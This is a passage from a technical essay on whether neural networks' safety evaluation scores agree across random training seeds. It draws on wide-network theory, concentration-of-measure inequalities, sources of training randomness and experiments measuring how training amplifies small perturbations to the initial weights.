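Training removes some of this variance. If we freeze the hidden layers and train only the output weights, we are again doing linear regression, with the activation vector φ as the input. Since φ has length about √w, this is the unfavourable case in the table. With one training example, the variance of a test prediction over initial output weights is about 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors of the test and training inputs. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.44 for c = 0.9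 and 0.14 for c = 0.99. More training examples reduce the variance if the test input's activation vector lies close to the span of theirs. Widening the network doesn't change these figures, because w cancels.

Training every layer leads to a similar result if the network is wide enough. The weights then move so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, a regime known as *lazy training*. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) notes that even an infinitely wide network keeps a fluctuation from its random initialisation after training. The paper removes it by storing the initial weights and subtracting the initial network's output from the current output, both during training and afterwards. This is useful in experiments, but without it developers have no guarantee that wide networks will agree on inputs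 unlike the training data.

### Quantities that do concentrate

Some quantities in these networks, such as the *neural tangent kernel*, become nearly the same across seeds. This kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other. With suitable scaling, it is an average over many units, so its fluctuations cancel as the network gets wider. Wide networks from different seeds therefore learn in nearly the same way, but they start from different functions.

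*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) measured the kernel's variance over 200 initialisations and found results consistent with the variance depending on the ratio of depth to width. If so, doubling both depth and width would leave the relative variance about the same. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) predicted that the kernel's randomness contributes to variation among trained networks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of weights, so a network needs 16 times as many weights to halve this contribution.

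Training can also be almost certain to succeed. In *A Framework for Overparameterized Learning*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2022) proved that gradient descent on sufficiently wide networks reaches a global minimum of the training loss, close to its starting point, with high probability over the initial weights and the data. Their main assumption is that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel is bounded away from zero, which lets training correct every kind of error. Nearly every seed then produces a network that fits the training data, but each network reaches a minimum near its own starting point.

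Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, used a concentration lemma for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables to prove that the training error of one type of network converges to a fixed value as the number of units, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. The network has one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Training sets only the output weights, by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. The penalty leaves exactly one best solution, so differences in the initial output weights don't affect the trained network.

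Predicting performance with their formula is 100 to 500 times faster than simulating the networks. The error on new data was harder to analyse, so they proposed a heuristic approximation and checked it against simulations on real images. Both results concern an error averaged over many examples, not the predictions for particular inputs.

### Output scalings with vanishing seed variance

Dividing the output by a larger number changes the picture. In Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, the output is

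(a₁φ₁ + … + a_wφ_w) / γw,

where the aᵢ are now standard Gaussians and γ is a constant that controls how much the hidden layers change during training. For γ = 1 the output is an average over units, so L in the output weights is about 1/√w. The untrained output therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. To compensate for the smaller output, the learning rate grows with the width, so predictions still change by a normal amount in each unit of training time.

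Theorists call this the *mean-field* scaling. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe it as equivalent to the maximal-update parameterisation, a set of rules for choosing initial weights and learning rates so that a network of any width keeps learning new features. The hidden layers still change substantially when the network is very wide, unlike in lazy training.

Training could amplify the small initial spread, so Bordelon and Pehlevan followed the predictions and kernels through training. They collected these quantities in a vector q and wrote its probability density over initialisations as proportional to exp(wS(q)), where S does not depend on the width w. As w grows, almost all of the probability gathers near the maximum of S, and the predictions and kernels fluctuate around that point with a variance proportional to 1/w.

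Suppose a prediction is nearly Gaussian over seeds, with a standard deviation of exactly 1/√w, where w is the network's width. For 99% of seeds to predict within 0.05 of the mean, the width must be about 2,700. For 99% to predict within 0.01, it must be about 66,000. The true constant multiplying 1/√w depends on the task, the depth and the amount of training, so these figures only illustrate the scaling.

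The method is an expansion in powers of 1/w, which is accurate for wide networks but gives no guaranteed bound at a particular width. For lazy training, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the predicted variance matched well with the variance across 500 two-layer networks of width 100, each trained on ten examples. For larger datasets and more realistic tasks, they found that the terms omitted from their leading approximation seem to matter. Variance in the kernels can also accumulate from layer to layer in deep networks.

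The amount of training data is a particular problem for large language models. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) warns that when the width is comparable to the number of training examples, the kernels behave like random matrices and differ significantly from their infinite-width limit. The MultiBERTs networks are 768 units wide, and each training run processed 512 million pieces of text, counting repeats, so an argument that needs the width to be much larger than the dataset doesn't apply to them.

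### Repeated training at different widths

Neal and colleagues also measured how variance changes with width. At each width, they trained 100 fully connected networks with one hidden layer, using ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets. They calculated the variance over seeds for each training set and averaged the results to get what they call the variance due to optimisation. On three image datasets, this variance decreased with width once the networks were over-parameterised. Resampling the data accounted for most of the remaining variance in wide networks.

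They also trained 100 networks at each of several widths to fit 80 noisy points from a sine wave, and plotted the learned functions. The curves differed visibly at width 15 and nearly coincided at width 10,000. These experiments are good evidence that widening a narrow network makes its results vary less across seeds. They do not show that the variance goes to zero, since it could fall and then level off. With standard scaling, the calculation for frozen hidden layers implies that it does level off, though the remaining variance may be very low when the test inputs closely resemble the training data.

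The trend also depends on how the step size is chosen. With only 100 training images, the total variance decreased with width when Neal and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each width, but followed a U-shaped curve when they used the same step size for every width.

Depth had the opposite effect to width. In plain networks, the total variance increased roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The variance rose much more slowly with an initialisation designed to preserve signals across many layers, and going from 25 to 200 layers raised the test error by only about 0.1%. Neal and colleagues did not separate the effects of seeds and training data in the depth experiments, so the increase in variance may not come from the seeds.

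Later experiments give some support to the mean-field predictions. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on CIFAR-10 and found that output variance was lower in wider networks and in those whose hidden layers changed more during training. *Adaptive kernel predictors* found that networks of different widths closely followed the infinite-width theory under the maximal-update scaling, while predictions under standard scaling were inconsistent across widths.

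Language models provide a less controlled test, because larger models usually differ in depth as well as width. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to the next token (a word or part of a word). Early in training, the models rapidly became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with their size, but the smaller ones never did.

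This is encouraging for large models, but the agreement was uneven. Models from different seeds agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on infrequent tokens and content words. Answers that give dangerous technical detail depend heavily on content words, so similar predictions on ordinary text may overstate how similar those answers would be across seeds. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews other repeated pretraining runs in which training was broadly stable across seeds but a few runs were clear outliers. It also cites evidence that trained language models can retain fingerprints of their seeds.

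### Why loss curves coincide

The theoretical result that comes closest to justifying reliance on a single run concerns the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Benning and Döring (2026), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, proved that under certain conditions the loss follows almost the same path from every starting point. The result does not require the loss function to be bowl-shaped or different runs to end at nearby weights.

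The theorem covers *gradient span algorithms*. An algorithm of this kind chooses each new set of weights by adding together multiples of the starting point and of the gradients it has computed so far:

θⱼ = hⱼθ₀ + hⱼ,₀∇f(θ₀) + … + hⱼ,ⱼ₋₁∇f(θⱼ₋₁),

where f is the loss and θⱼ is the vector of weights after j steps. The coefficients may depend on the losses seen so far and on the lengths and inner products of the gradients and the starting point, but not on individual coordinates. Gradient descent, common forms of momentum and the conjugate gradient method all qualify. The popular optimiser Adam does not, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

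The loss is an *isotropic Gaussian random function*, which is a Gaussian process over weight vectors whose distribution stays the same if we rotate or reflect the weight space. The randomness of the loss is separate from the randomness of the initial weights. The covariance between the losses at two weight vectors depends only on the vectors' lengths and inner product, and is proportional to 1/n.

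Under some smoothness conditions, and if all starting points have the same length, there are fixed numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, … such that for every step j and every ε > 0

P( |f(θⱼ) − cⱼ| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The gradients' lengths and inner products also converge to fixed values. Two runs from independent starting points on the same loss function therefore have nearly identical loss curves, and they meet a stopping rule based on the gradient's length at nearly the same step. The starting points must have equal length, which is a reasonable requirement because standard initialisation methods give nearly the same length every time in high dimension.

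For example, suppose that the loss has mean 1 everywhere and that the covariance between its values at x and y is exp(−|x − y|²/2)/n, with n equal to a million. At a random starting point, the loss is 1, give or take 0.001. The gradient has a million independent components, each about 0.001, so by the law of large numbers its length is 1, give or take 0.0007. Given the loss and gradient at the start, the loss elsewhere is still Gaussian, with a mean we can calculate and a variance of order 1/n. After a step of length 1 against the gradient, the loss is 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.0009.

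The next gradient has two parts. The earlier losses and gradients almost determine its component in the directions already explored. The rest is spread randomly over nearly a million unexplored directions, so its length is again predictable. The full proof repeats this argument at each step and also accounts for how each new point depends on the random function.

This differs from applying Lévy's lemma to the loss. The lemma concerns randomly chosen weights, where the loss is almost always close to its mean, whereas training follows the gradient to weights where the loss is unusually low. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, points out that the value at any fixed point approaches the mean as n grows, but the gradient does not shrink, so an optimiser can still find points where the value is far from the mean.

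Benning and Döring illustrated the effect by training a convolutional network with 2.3 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. They ran each of three optimiser settings ten times from random initialisations, and the ten loss curves for each setting were nearly the same. The effect also appeared with Adam, which the theorem does not cover. Benning's thesis reproduces an earlier experiment in automated machine learning, where each of five hyperparameter settings gave similar validation accuracy across ten runs.

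Because of this regularity, researchers in that field try each setting only once. Benning and Döring explain in the abstract of their published paper that this is reasonable because "the optimization progress of a single run is already representative". This is sensible advice for choosing a learning rate, because the developer wants to know how quickly the loss will fall.

It is less clear whether the theorem explains the behaviour of real networks. It is a limit theorem for a fixed number of steps, so it does not establish how many weights are enough for a training run of a given length. It also uses the exact gradient of the loss, which leaves out the randomness of drawing training examples in batches. Without isotropy, the result can fail. In Benning and Döring's example, the loss depends on only one direction in the space of weights, and its path can depend heavily on the starting point,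 however many other weights there are. They exclude such functions for not fitting the regular curves seen in practice, which is a reason to choose the model but does not prove that network losses are isotropic.

Even if the theorem applied exactly, it would cover only the loss and its gradients, so predictions could still differ between seeds. For example, in over-parameterised linear regression with a million weights and 1,000 training examples, every seed reaches a training loss of zero. But for a test input of length √n in a random direction, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1 across seeds.

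A safety score may be closely tied to the loss. If post-training penalises a model for complying with a certain type of request, for example, average compliance with similar requests may follow the loss and agree across seeds. But training may include few examples that resemble an unusual jailbreak. The loss is then a poor predictor of the model's response, which may differ across seeds. Stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues revealed differences of this kind between equally accurate networks.

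## Is the randomness in a seed isotropic?

The results so far mostly treat the initial weights as the only random input. A real training run has others, and part 1 of the argument must hold for each of them. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes both algorithmic sources, which developers add because they help training, and implementation sources, which come from the hardware and software.

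| Source | Kind of randomness | Does the seed fix it? | Theorem that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Independent continuous draws | Yes | Gaussian form of Lévy's lemma |
| Independently drawn batches | Independent discrete draws | Yes | McDiarmid's inequality |
| Shuffled data | Random permutation | Yes | Permutation version of McDiarmid's inequality |
| Dropout | Independent coin flips | Yes | McDiarmid's or Talagrand's inequality |
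| Hardware effects | Rounding differences | No | None without further assumptions |

No source of randomness in training is small enough to ignore. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports training a small image network 100 times for each source, varying only that source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for the initial weights, 0.25 for data order and 0.22 for hardware effects. Varying everything at once, including random alterations of the images, gave only 0.26, whereas independent, additive effects would have given about 0.47. Fixing the initial weights therefore removed little of the variation.

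### Initial weights

Under the common He initialisation, each weight is an independent Gaussian whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. As Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect*, this distribution is not uniform in all directions. For example, a network's weights have variance 0.002 in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 0.0005 in a layer with 4,000.

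Dividing every weight by its own standard deviation makes the vector isotropic, but it also changes the score's slope. If the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of raw distance within either layer, its slope in standard units is at most 0.0045 in the first layer and 0.0022 in the second. Over both layers together, the slope is at most 0.005, the square root of the sum of the two squared bounds. L therefore already accounts for the differences between layers. Biases and normalisation weights start at constant values, so they add no randomness.

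Some initialisations are not Gaussian. The MultiBERTs weights came from a Gaussian with its tails cut off, and some software draws weights uniformly from an interval. Both methods give vectors that concentrate but are not isotropic. They concentrate because of a general rule. *Concentration of solutions to random equations with concentration of measure hypotheses* (Couillet and Louart, 2020) states that a Lipschitz transformation of a concentrated vector is also concentrated, and that the transformation's Lipschitz constant multiplies the scale of the fluctuations.

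We can produce a uniform weight with variance 1 by drawing a standard Gaussian and applying a fixed function with maximum slope 1.38. The limit on L for the score then falls from 0.0154 to 0.0111. For a symmetrically truncated Gaussian, the maximum slope is below 1, so the limit does not tighten.

Independence matters more than the exact shape of the distribution. In a counterexample from Couillet and Louart, every entry of a vector is a copy of one standard Gaussian number. The sum of a million entries divided by 1,000 is a function with L = 1. Its standard deviation is 1 if the entries are independent and 1,000 if they are copies.

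The initial weights therefore satisfy part 1. *Concentration of measure for non-linear random matrices with applications to neural networks* (Adamczak, 2025) also proves concentration inequalities for Lipschitz functions of a random network's layer outputs. Those results describe the network at initialisation, so they do not show that a score still concentrates after training.

### Batches, shuffles and coin flips

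For discrete choices such as data order, the usual substitute for Lévy's lemma is *McDiarmid's inequality*, also known as the bounded-differences inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random draws of any kind, and suppose that replacing Xᵢ alone never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then, in the form given in *Sampling permutations satisfying constraints within the lopsided local lemma regime* (2024),

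P( |f − Ef| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) presents a proof that reveals the draws one at a time. Before training, the best forecast of the final score is its mean. Each batch then revises the forecast, and the i-th revision D averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. A bound due to Hoeffding says that any such revision satisfies E exp(λD) ≤ exp(λ²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these bounds gives

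E exp(λ(f − Ef)) ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8),

and Markov's inequality finishes the proof, as in the Gaussian case.

Suppose a run uses one million independently drawn batches, and at most 1% of data orders may give a score more than 0.05 from the mean. If every batch has the same limit c, the inequality guarantees this when

c ≤ 0.05 √(2 / (1,000,000 × ln 200)) ≈ 0.00003.

A million changes of that size in the same direction would add up to about 30, far more than the score's whole range. But independent changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation is at most 0.015.

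The limit is still strict because it applies to the most influential replacement of a batch possible, whatever the other batches are, and to its effect after all the remaining training. Batches may differ in influence, because only the sum of the squared influences matters, but a single early batch that could move the final score by 0.031 would bring that sum to its limit.

Some evaluations are too coarse to meet the limit usefully. Suppose a model always gives the same response to a given prompt, and the evaluation marks each of 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe. The score then moves in steps of 0.00033, so a limit of c = 0.00003 would require that no batch change it. The inequality is more useful when responses are random and the score averages the probabilities of unsafe responses, which can change gradually.

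Training code usually shuffles the dataset and works through it, so the batches are not independent. *Littlestone Classes are Privately Online Learnable* (2021) handles this by treating a random shuffle as a series of independent random swaps. Changing one swap affects at most three positions in the final order, so if c is the largest effect of changing one position, McDiarmid's inequality applies to the swaps with 3c in place of c. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) gives the resulting one-tailed bound as exp(−2t²/9nc²).

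With a million shuffled batches, c may be at most about 0.00001. If the code instead shuffles individual examples, with 256 in each batch, n is 256 million and each example may move the score by at most about 0.0000006.

Dropout adds independent coin flips at every step. Since each Xᵢ can be a draw of any kind, we can treat a step's batch and its coin flips as one draw. With a million steps, n is still a million, and c becomes the largest effect of replacing both the batch and the flips at one step.

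Michel Talagrand studied such independent draws systematically in the memoir *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. One of Talagrand's inequalities, which *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) reviews, is closer to Lévy's lemma. It applies to independent variables between 0 and 1 and a function f that is *convex*, meaning that its value at the midpoint of any line segment is at most the average of its values at the ends. If f is also L-Lipschitz and has median M, then

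P( |f − M| ≥ t ) ≤ 4 exp(−t²/4L²).

As in the Gaussian bound, n does not appear, but convexity is essential. For example, let f be the distance from a sequence of a million fair coin flips, recorded as zeros and ones, to the nearest such sequence with at most 500,000 ones. This function has L = 1 but is not convex. It is 0 for half of all sequences and at least 22 for about 16% of them. A function of a Gaussian vector with L = 1 could almost never vary that much.

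There is no particular reason to expect a safety score to be convex in dropout's coin flips. Couillet and Louart also note that this convex form of concentration is stable only under affine transformations (linear maps plus a constant shift). Training steps are generally not affine, so McDiarmid's inequality is the safer choice for dropout.

Covering the initial weights and the batches together requires that the score stay close to its average over initialisations for any fixed sequence of batches, and that this average vary little between sequences. If an evaluator allows a deviation of 0.025 and a failure rate of 0.5% for each condition, the permitted L falls to about 0.0072 and the permitted c to about 0.000014.

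### Hardware effects

Hardware effects begin as tiny rounding differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) traces these to the order in which a processor combines partial sums. In one test for *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, a single operation's output changed by 0.003%.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) isolated this source of randomness by fixing all the others. Repeated runs on a CPU then gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final predictions differed noticeably.

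McDiarmid's inequality would apply to hardware effects if they were independent from step to step, but a processor's design doesn't guarantee this. A pattern in how the processor schedules work could persist throughout a run. If developers switch these effects off, the bound covers only runs trained without them.

### Trained weights are not isotropic

Training changes the distribution of the weights considerably. One way to see this is through a matrix's *singular values*, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. According to the *Marchenko–Pastur law*, which *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, these values are predictable for a large matrix of independent random entries. If the matrix has m rows and p columns and its entries have variance σ², nearly all of its squared singular values, divided by m, lie between

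σ²(1 − √(p/m))² and σ²(1 + √(p/m))².

For a square matrix with σ = 1, the upper limit is 4. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) applies this law to language models' attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. It classifies singular values above the limit as learned structure but warns that the limit is only approximate for trained weights.

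Well-trained models depart from randomness in more than a few outliers. *Diffract* (2026) describes a heavy tail in which the density of the squared singular values λ falls off as λ^(−α), with α between 1.5 and 5. A smaller α indicates stronger correlations among the weights and, empirically, a better model.

Even one trained matrix can rule out isotropy, because a large isotropic random matrix would almost certainly follow the Marchenko–Pastur law apart from its overall scale. Ruling out isotropy does not, however, show that concentration of measure cannot apply to trained networks.

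But in F(A(θ₀, ξ)) the random input is the initialisation θ₀, and the training map A is part of the function. The theorem requires no assumption about the distribution of A's output. Couillet and Louart give the example of image generators, which turn Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. The pixels of a generated cat picture are far from isotropic, but the pictures concentrate because they are Lipschitz functions of the noise.

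The anisotropy does undermine a different argument. Limiting how much training amplifies a change in the initialisation is difficult, so an evaluator might prefer to leave training out. The trained weights would then be the random vector, and only the evaluation F would need to be smooth. Since trained weights are not standard Gaussian, the evaluator could not use the Gaussian theorem and would have to prove a replacement, such as a Poincaré inequality for the trained distribution:

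Var f ≤ C E|∇f|².

The *Poincaré constant* C is 1 for a standard Gaussian vector. A *logarithmic Sobolev inequality* is stronger and has the form

E(f² ln f²) − E(f²) ln E(f²) ≤ C′ E|∇f|².

Chafaï and Malrieu (2008) explain in *On fine properties of mixtures with respect to concentration of measure* that concentration of measure implies that an L-Lipschitz function deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/C′L²). The constant C′ depends on the distribution and is 2 for a standard Gaussian vector.

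Unequal variances are manageable. For any Gaussian vector, C is the largest variance in any direction. If a few learned directions had variance 100 and the rest had variance 1, C would be 100 and the permitted root-mean-square slope would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005.

### Two clusters of trained weights

Separate clusters weaken concentration much more than unequal variances do. Suppose half of all seeds produce weights near one centre and half near another, a distance d away, with a standard Gaussian spread around each. Let x be the position along the line between the centres, measured from the midpoint, and let the test function f equal −1 for x below −1, 1 for x above 1, and x in between.

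If the clusters are well separated, f is −1 on almost all of one and 1 on almost all of the other, so its variance is close to 1. Its slope is 1 in the gap between x = −1 and x = 1 and 0 everywhere else. E|∇f|² is therefore the share of seeds in the gap, which is at most ½ exp(−(d − 2)²/8). Dividing the variance by this share shows that C is at least about

2 exp((d − 2)²/8).

This grows exponentially with the squared separation. The exact share of seeds in the gap gives a lower bound on C of 43 for d = 6, about 31,600 for d = 10 and about a billion for d = 14. Chafaï and Malrieu proved an upper bound, which is about 1.7 million for d = 10. They also note that C is infinite if a region of zero probability separates the clusters.

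Schlichting (2018), in *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures*, extended the upper bounds to any number of dimensions and explained that a factor exponential in the squared distance is unavoidable. This is because the test function changes only in the gap, where there are almost no trained networks, so its average slope is tiny even though its values in the two clusters differ by 2. With C = 31,600, the permitted root-mean-square slope falls from 0.005 to 0.000028.

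A limit on the steepest slope is more useful here because it also applies in the gap between the clusters. A theorem of Chafaï and Malrieu implies that this mixture behaves as if L were √(1 + d²/4) times larger. For clusters 10 units apart (d = 10), the factor is 5.1, so the permitted L falls from 0.0154 to 0.0030. For clusters 1,000 units apart, the permitted L falls to about 0.00003.

Amplification is also a problem if we treat the trained weights as the random vector. A transformation with Lipschitz constant S multiplies the Poincaré constant by at most S². If the other random choices are fixed, a training map that turns standard Gaussian initialisations into these clusters at d = 10 must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least 178.

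Safety scores could be the same across seeds even if the Poincaré constant is huge. Swapping two hidden units gives an equivalent network, and with standard initialisations, training is equally likely to produce either version. Trained weights could therefore form many distant clusters that are relabelled copies of one network, all with the same score.

### Fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning one checkpoint repeatedly involves much less randomness. In Chang and colleagues' work, only the order of the examples varies. With 10,000 independently drawn batches, McDiarmid's inequality would allow each one to move the score by 0.0003, ten times as much as with a million. Concentration of measure may therefore explain why fine-tuning seeds agree closely, but the scores concentrate around the mean for one pretrained checkpoint.

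Let S stand for the pretraining run. The variance over complete runs has two parts:

Var(score) = E[ Var(score | S) ] + Var( E[score | S] ).

Repeated fine-tuning from one checkpoint measures the variance within that checkpoint, which contributes to the first term. It gives no information about the second term, the variance between pretraining runs, which can be important. Chang and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed affected which jailbreaks worked far more than changing the post-training seed did.

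Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 across fine-tuning seeds, while the averages for different pretrained checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.05. Twenty fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint would nearly all score within 0.01 of their average, but that average would typically be about 0.05 away from the mean for the whole recipe. More fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint would not reduce that gap.

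## How strongly training amplifies a change in the seed

Part 2 of the argument requires the final safety score to change only slightly when the initialisation changes slightly. In the earlier example, the limit was a slope of 0.0154 per standard unit. Such a limit is hard to guarantee because each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference between two runs can grow.

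### Three Lipschitz constants

A network has several Lipschitz constants, depending on what we change and what we hold fixed.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the constant limits |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The trained weights | The effect of a small change to an input on the network's output |
| The trained weights | The evaluation | The effect of a small edit to a finished network on its score |
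| The initialisation | The recipe and the other random choices | The effect of a small change before training on the final score |

Concentration over seeds depends on the constant for the initial weights, which can differ from the constants for the input and the trained weights even in a very simple model. In the earlier linear model with two weights, the trained prediction for (1, 1) is 3 + b, where b is the initial value of the second weight. The slope of this prediction is √(9 + b²) in the input, which is at least 3, and √2 in the trained weights. Its slope in the initial weights is 1, because training discards the first weight's initial value but keeps the second's.

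Most research concerns the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, which is relevant to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that alter the output. Geuchen, Heindl and colleagues proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (2023) that for an untrained network with one hidden layer and d input numbers, this constant is of order √d at any width. Training then increases it. In *Some Intriguing Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), Khromov and Singh tracked the steepest slope at any training example in two fully connected networks. During training, it grew 63-fold at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536.

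These results do not settle part 2, because a network can respond smoothly to its inputs even if a slightly different initialisation would have produced a very different network.

### Multiplying the steps together

The chain rule connects the initialisation to the final score. In plain gradient descent, one step replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where ℓ is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Now start a second run at θ + δ, for a very small δ. Its gradient is approximately ∇ℓ(θ) + Hδ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. After the step, the difference between the two runs is therefore

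δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. After T steps the difference is

(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)δ.

One training step with learning rate η multiplies a small difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that difference. If h is between 0 and 2/η, the difference does not grow. If h is negative, as at the top of a ridge, the runs move apart. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.1, for example, each step multiplies the difference by 1.01. If h is above 2/η, each run overshoots the minimum in that direction, and the difference changes sign and grows.

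To bound L, let aₜ be the largest factor by which step t can stretch a perturbation, whatever the initialisation, and let W be the largest slope of the score in the trained weights. If every initial weight has standard deviation σ, then

L ≤ σ W a₀a₁ … a_{T−1}.

If every factor is 1.01, their product after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Even with σ = 0.02 and a very smooth evaluation (W = 0.001), the bound on L is then 0.42, which is 27 times the limit. Certifying this recipe would require a product of at most 770. Over the two million steps of a MultiBERTs run, the average factor could then be no more than about 1.0000033.

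Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding chain rule for AdamW in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. A small difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes both running averages and, through them, later updates. The chain rule therefore has to track differences in the weights and in both averages, and two runs with identical weights can still separate if their averages differ.

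A large product does not prove that L is large. If one step doubles perturbations in the first of two directions and halves them in the second, and the next step does the reverse, the largest factor of each step is 2 and the bound is 4, but the two steps together leave every perturbation unchanged. Such bounds can be extremely loose. Khromov and Singh bounded the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input for ResNet50, an image network, by multiplying the largest factors of each layer. Their bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured.

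The linear approximation also stops working once the runs have separated noticeably. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) replaced a network's loss with its local quadratic approximation, for which the product formula is exact. Training on the approximation typically diverged quickly, while training on the real loss remained stable. The chain rule therefore explains how amplification can happen, but the amount of amplification has to be measured in experiments.

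### The amplification in a small network

Researchers can calculate the whole product for a small enough network. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise handwritten digits and computed the derivative of every trained weight with respect to every initial weight. The singular values of this matrix are the factors by which training stretches small perturbations in different directions.

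About 3,000 of the directions had a factor extremely close to 1, so training left perturbations along them almost unchanged. Training shrank perturbations along about 750 directions and magnified them along roughly 500, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Belrose and Scherlis attribute the magnification to the loss being non-convex, since gradient descent with a stable step size never magnifies a perturbation on a convex loss.

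This supports one assumption of Neal and colleagues' theorem but not another. They assumed that training leaves part of the initialisation untouched, which fits the 3,000 neutral directions. They also assumed that the rest always ends in the same place, which would require factors of 0 in all the other directions.

Perturbing the trained weights along the neutral directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, but on white noise the effect was about as large as that of perturbations in other directions. As in over-parameterised linear regression, initial values that training leaves unchanged can still influence responses to unusual inputs. They could likewise affect the results of an evaluation made up of unusual jailbreaks.

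### The Butterfly Effect experiments

Calculating every derivative is impractical for larger networks, but researchers can perturb one run and observe the result. Kwok and colleagues did this systematically and took care to separate the perturbation's effect from the other randomness in training. Their main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

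They trained a network up to a chosen time, then copied it and added a small perturbation to the copy. They trained both networks to the end with the same batches, the same random image alterations and deterministic hardware operations. Without a perturbation, the two networks ended up identical, so any difference came from the perturbation and its amplification. Some perturbations were Gaussian, with the same relative scale in each layer as the initialisation. Others pointed along the gradient of one random batch, which imitates an extra training step.

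Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of final weights, but distance alone does not reveal whether the networks differ in any important way. They therefore also measured the *loss barrier*. This involves moving in a straight line from one set of weights θ to the other, θ′, and finding the largest value of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. If both networks have a training loss of 0.13 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.13, the barrier is at least 1. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same *basin*, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier means that they reached different ones. As a further check, Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' internal responses to the same inputs.

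At initialisation, a perturbation 0.01% the size of the weights reliably led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even though this change was far smaller than ordinary hardware noise. The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at this stage, since both Gaussian and batch perturbations produced high barriers.

Sensitivity then fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only perturbations 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. The first few steps therefore influence which basin a run reaches more than later steps do.

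A different ordering of hidden units does not seem to explain the barriers between the two networks. When Kwok and colleagues permuted one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might find a permutation that theirs missed, but the same method does lower barriers between networks from different initialisations. The networks' internal responses also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, and averaging their outputs improved accuracy more when their responses were less alike. These patterns would not appear if the networks differed only in the order of their units.

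Using a wider and shallower network made training more stable, as did a longer *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Combining the two reduced the barriers further but did not remove them. Training was less stable with Adam than with ordinary gradient descent, which is discouraging for language models.

### Fine-tuning and longer pretraining

Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues report that pretrained networks reach different solutions only after perturbations much larger than typical random effects. Longer pretraining generally made image networks more stable. These results are consistent with the close agreement that Chang and colleagues found between post-training seeds.

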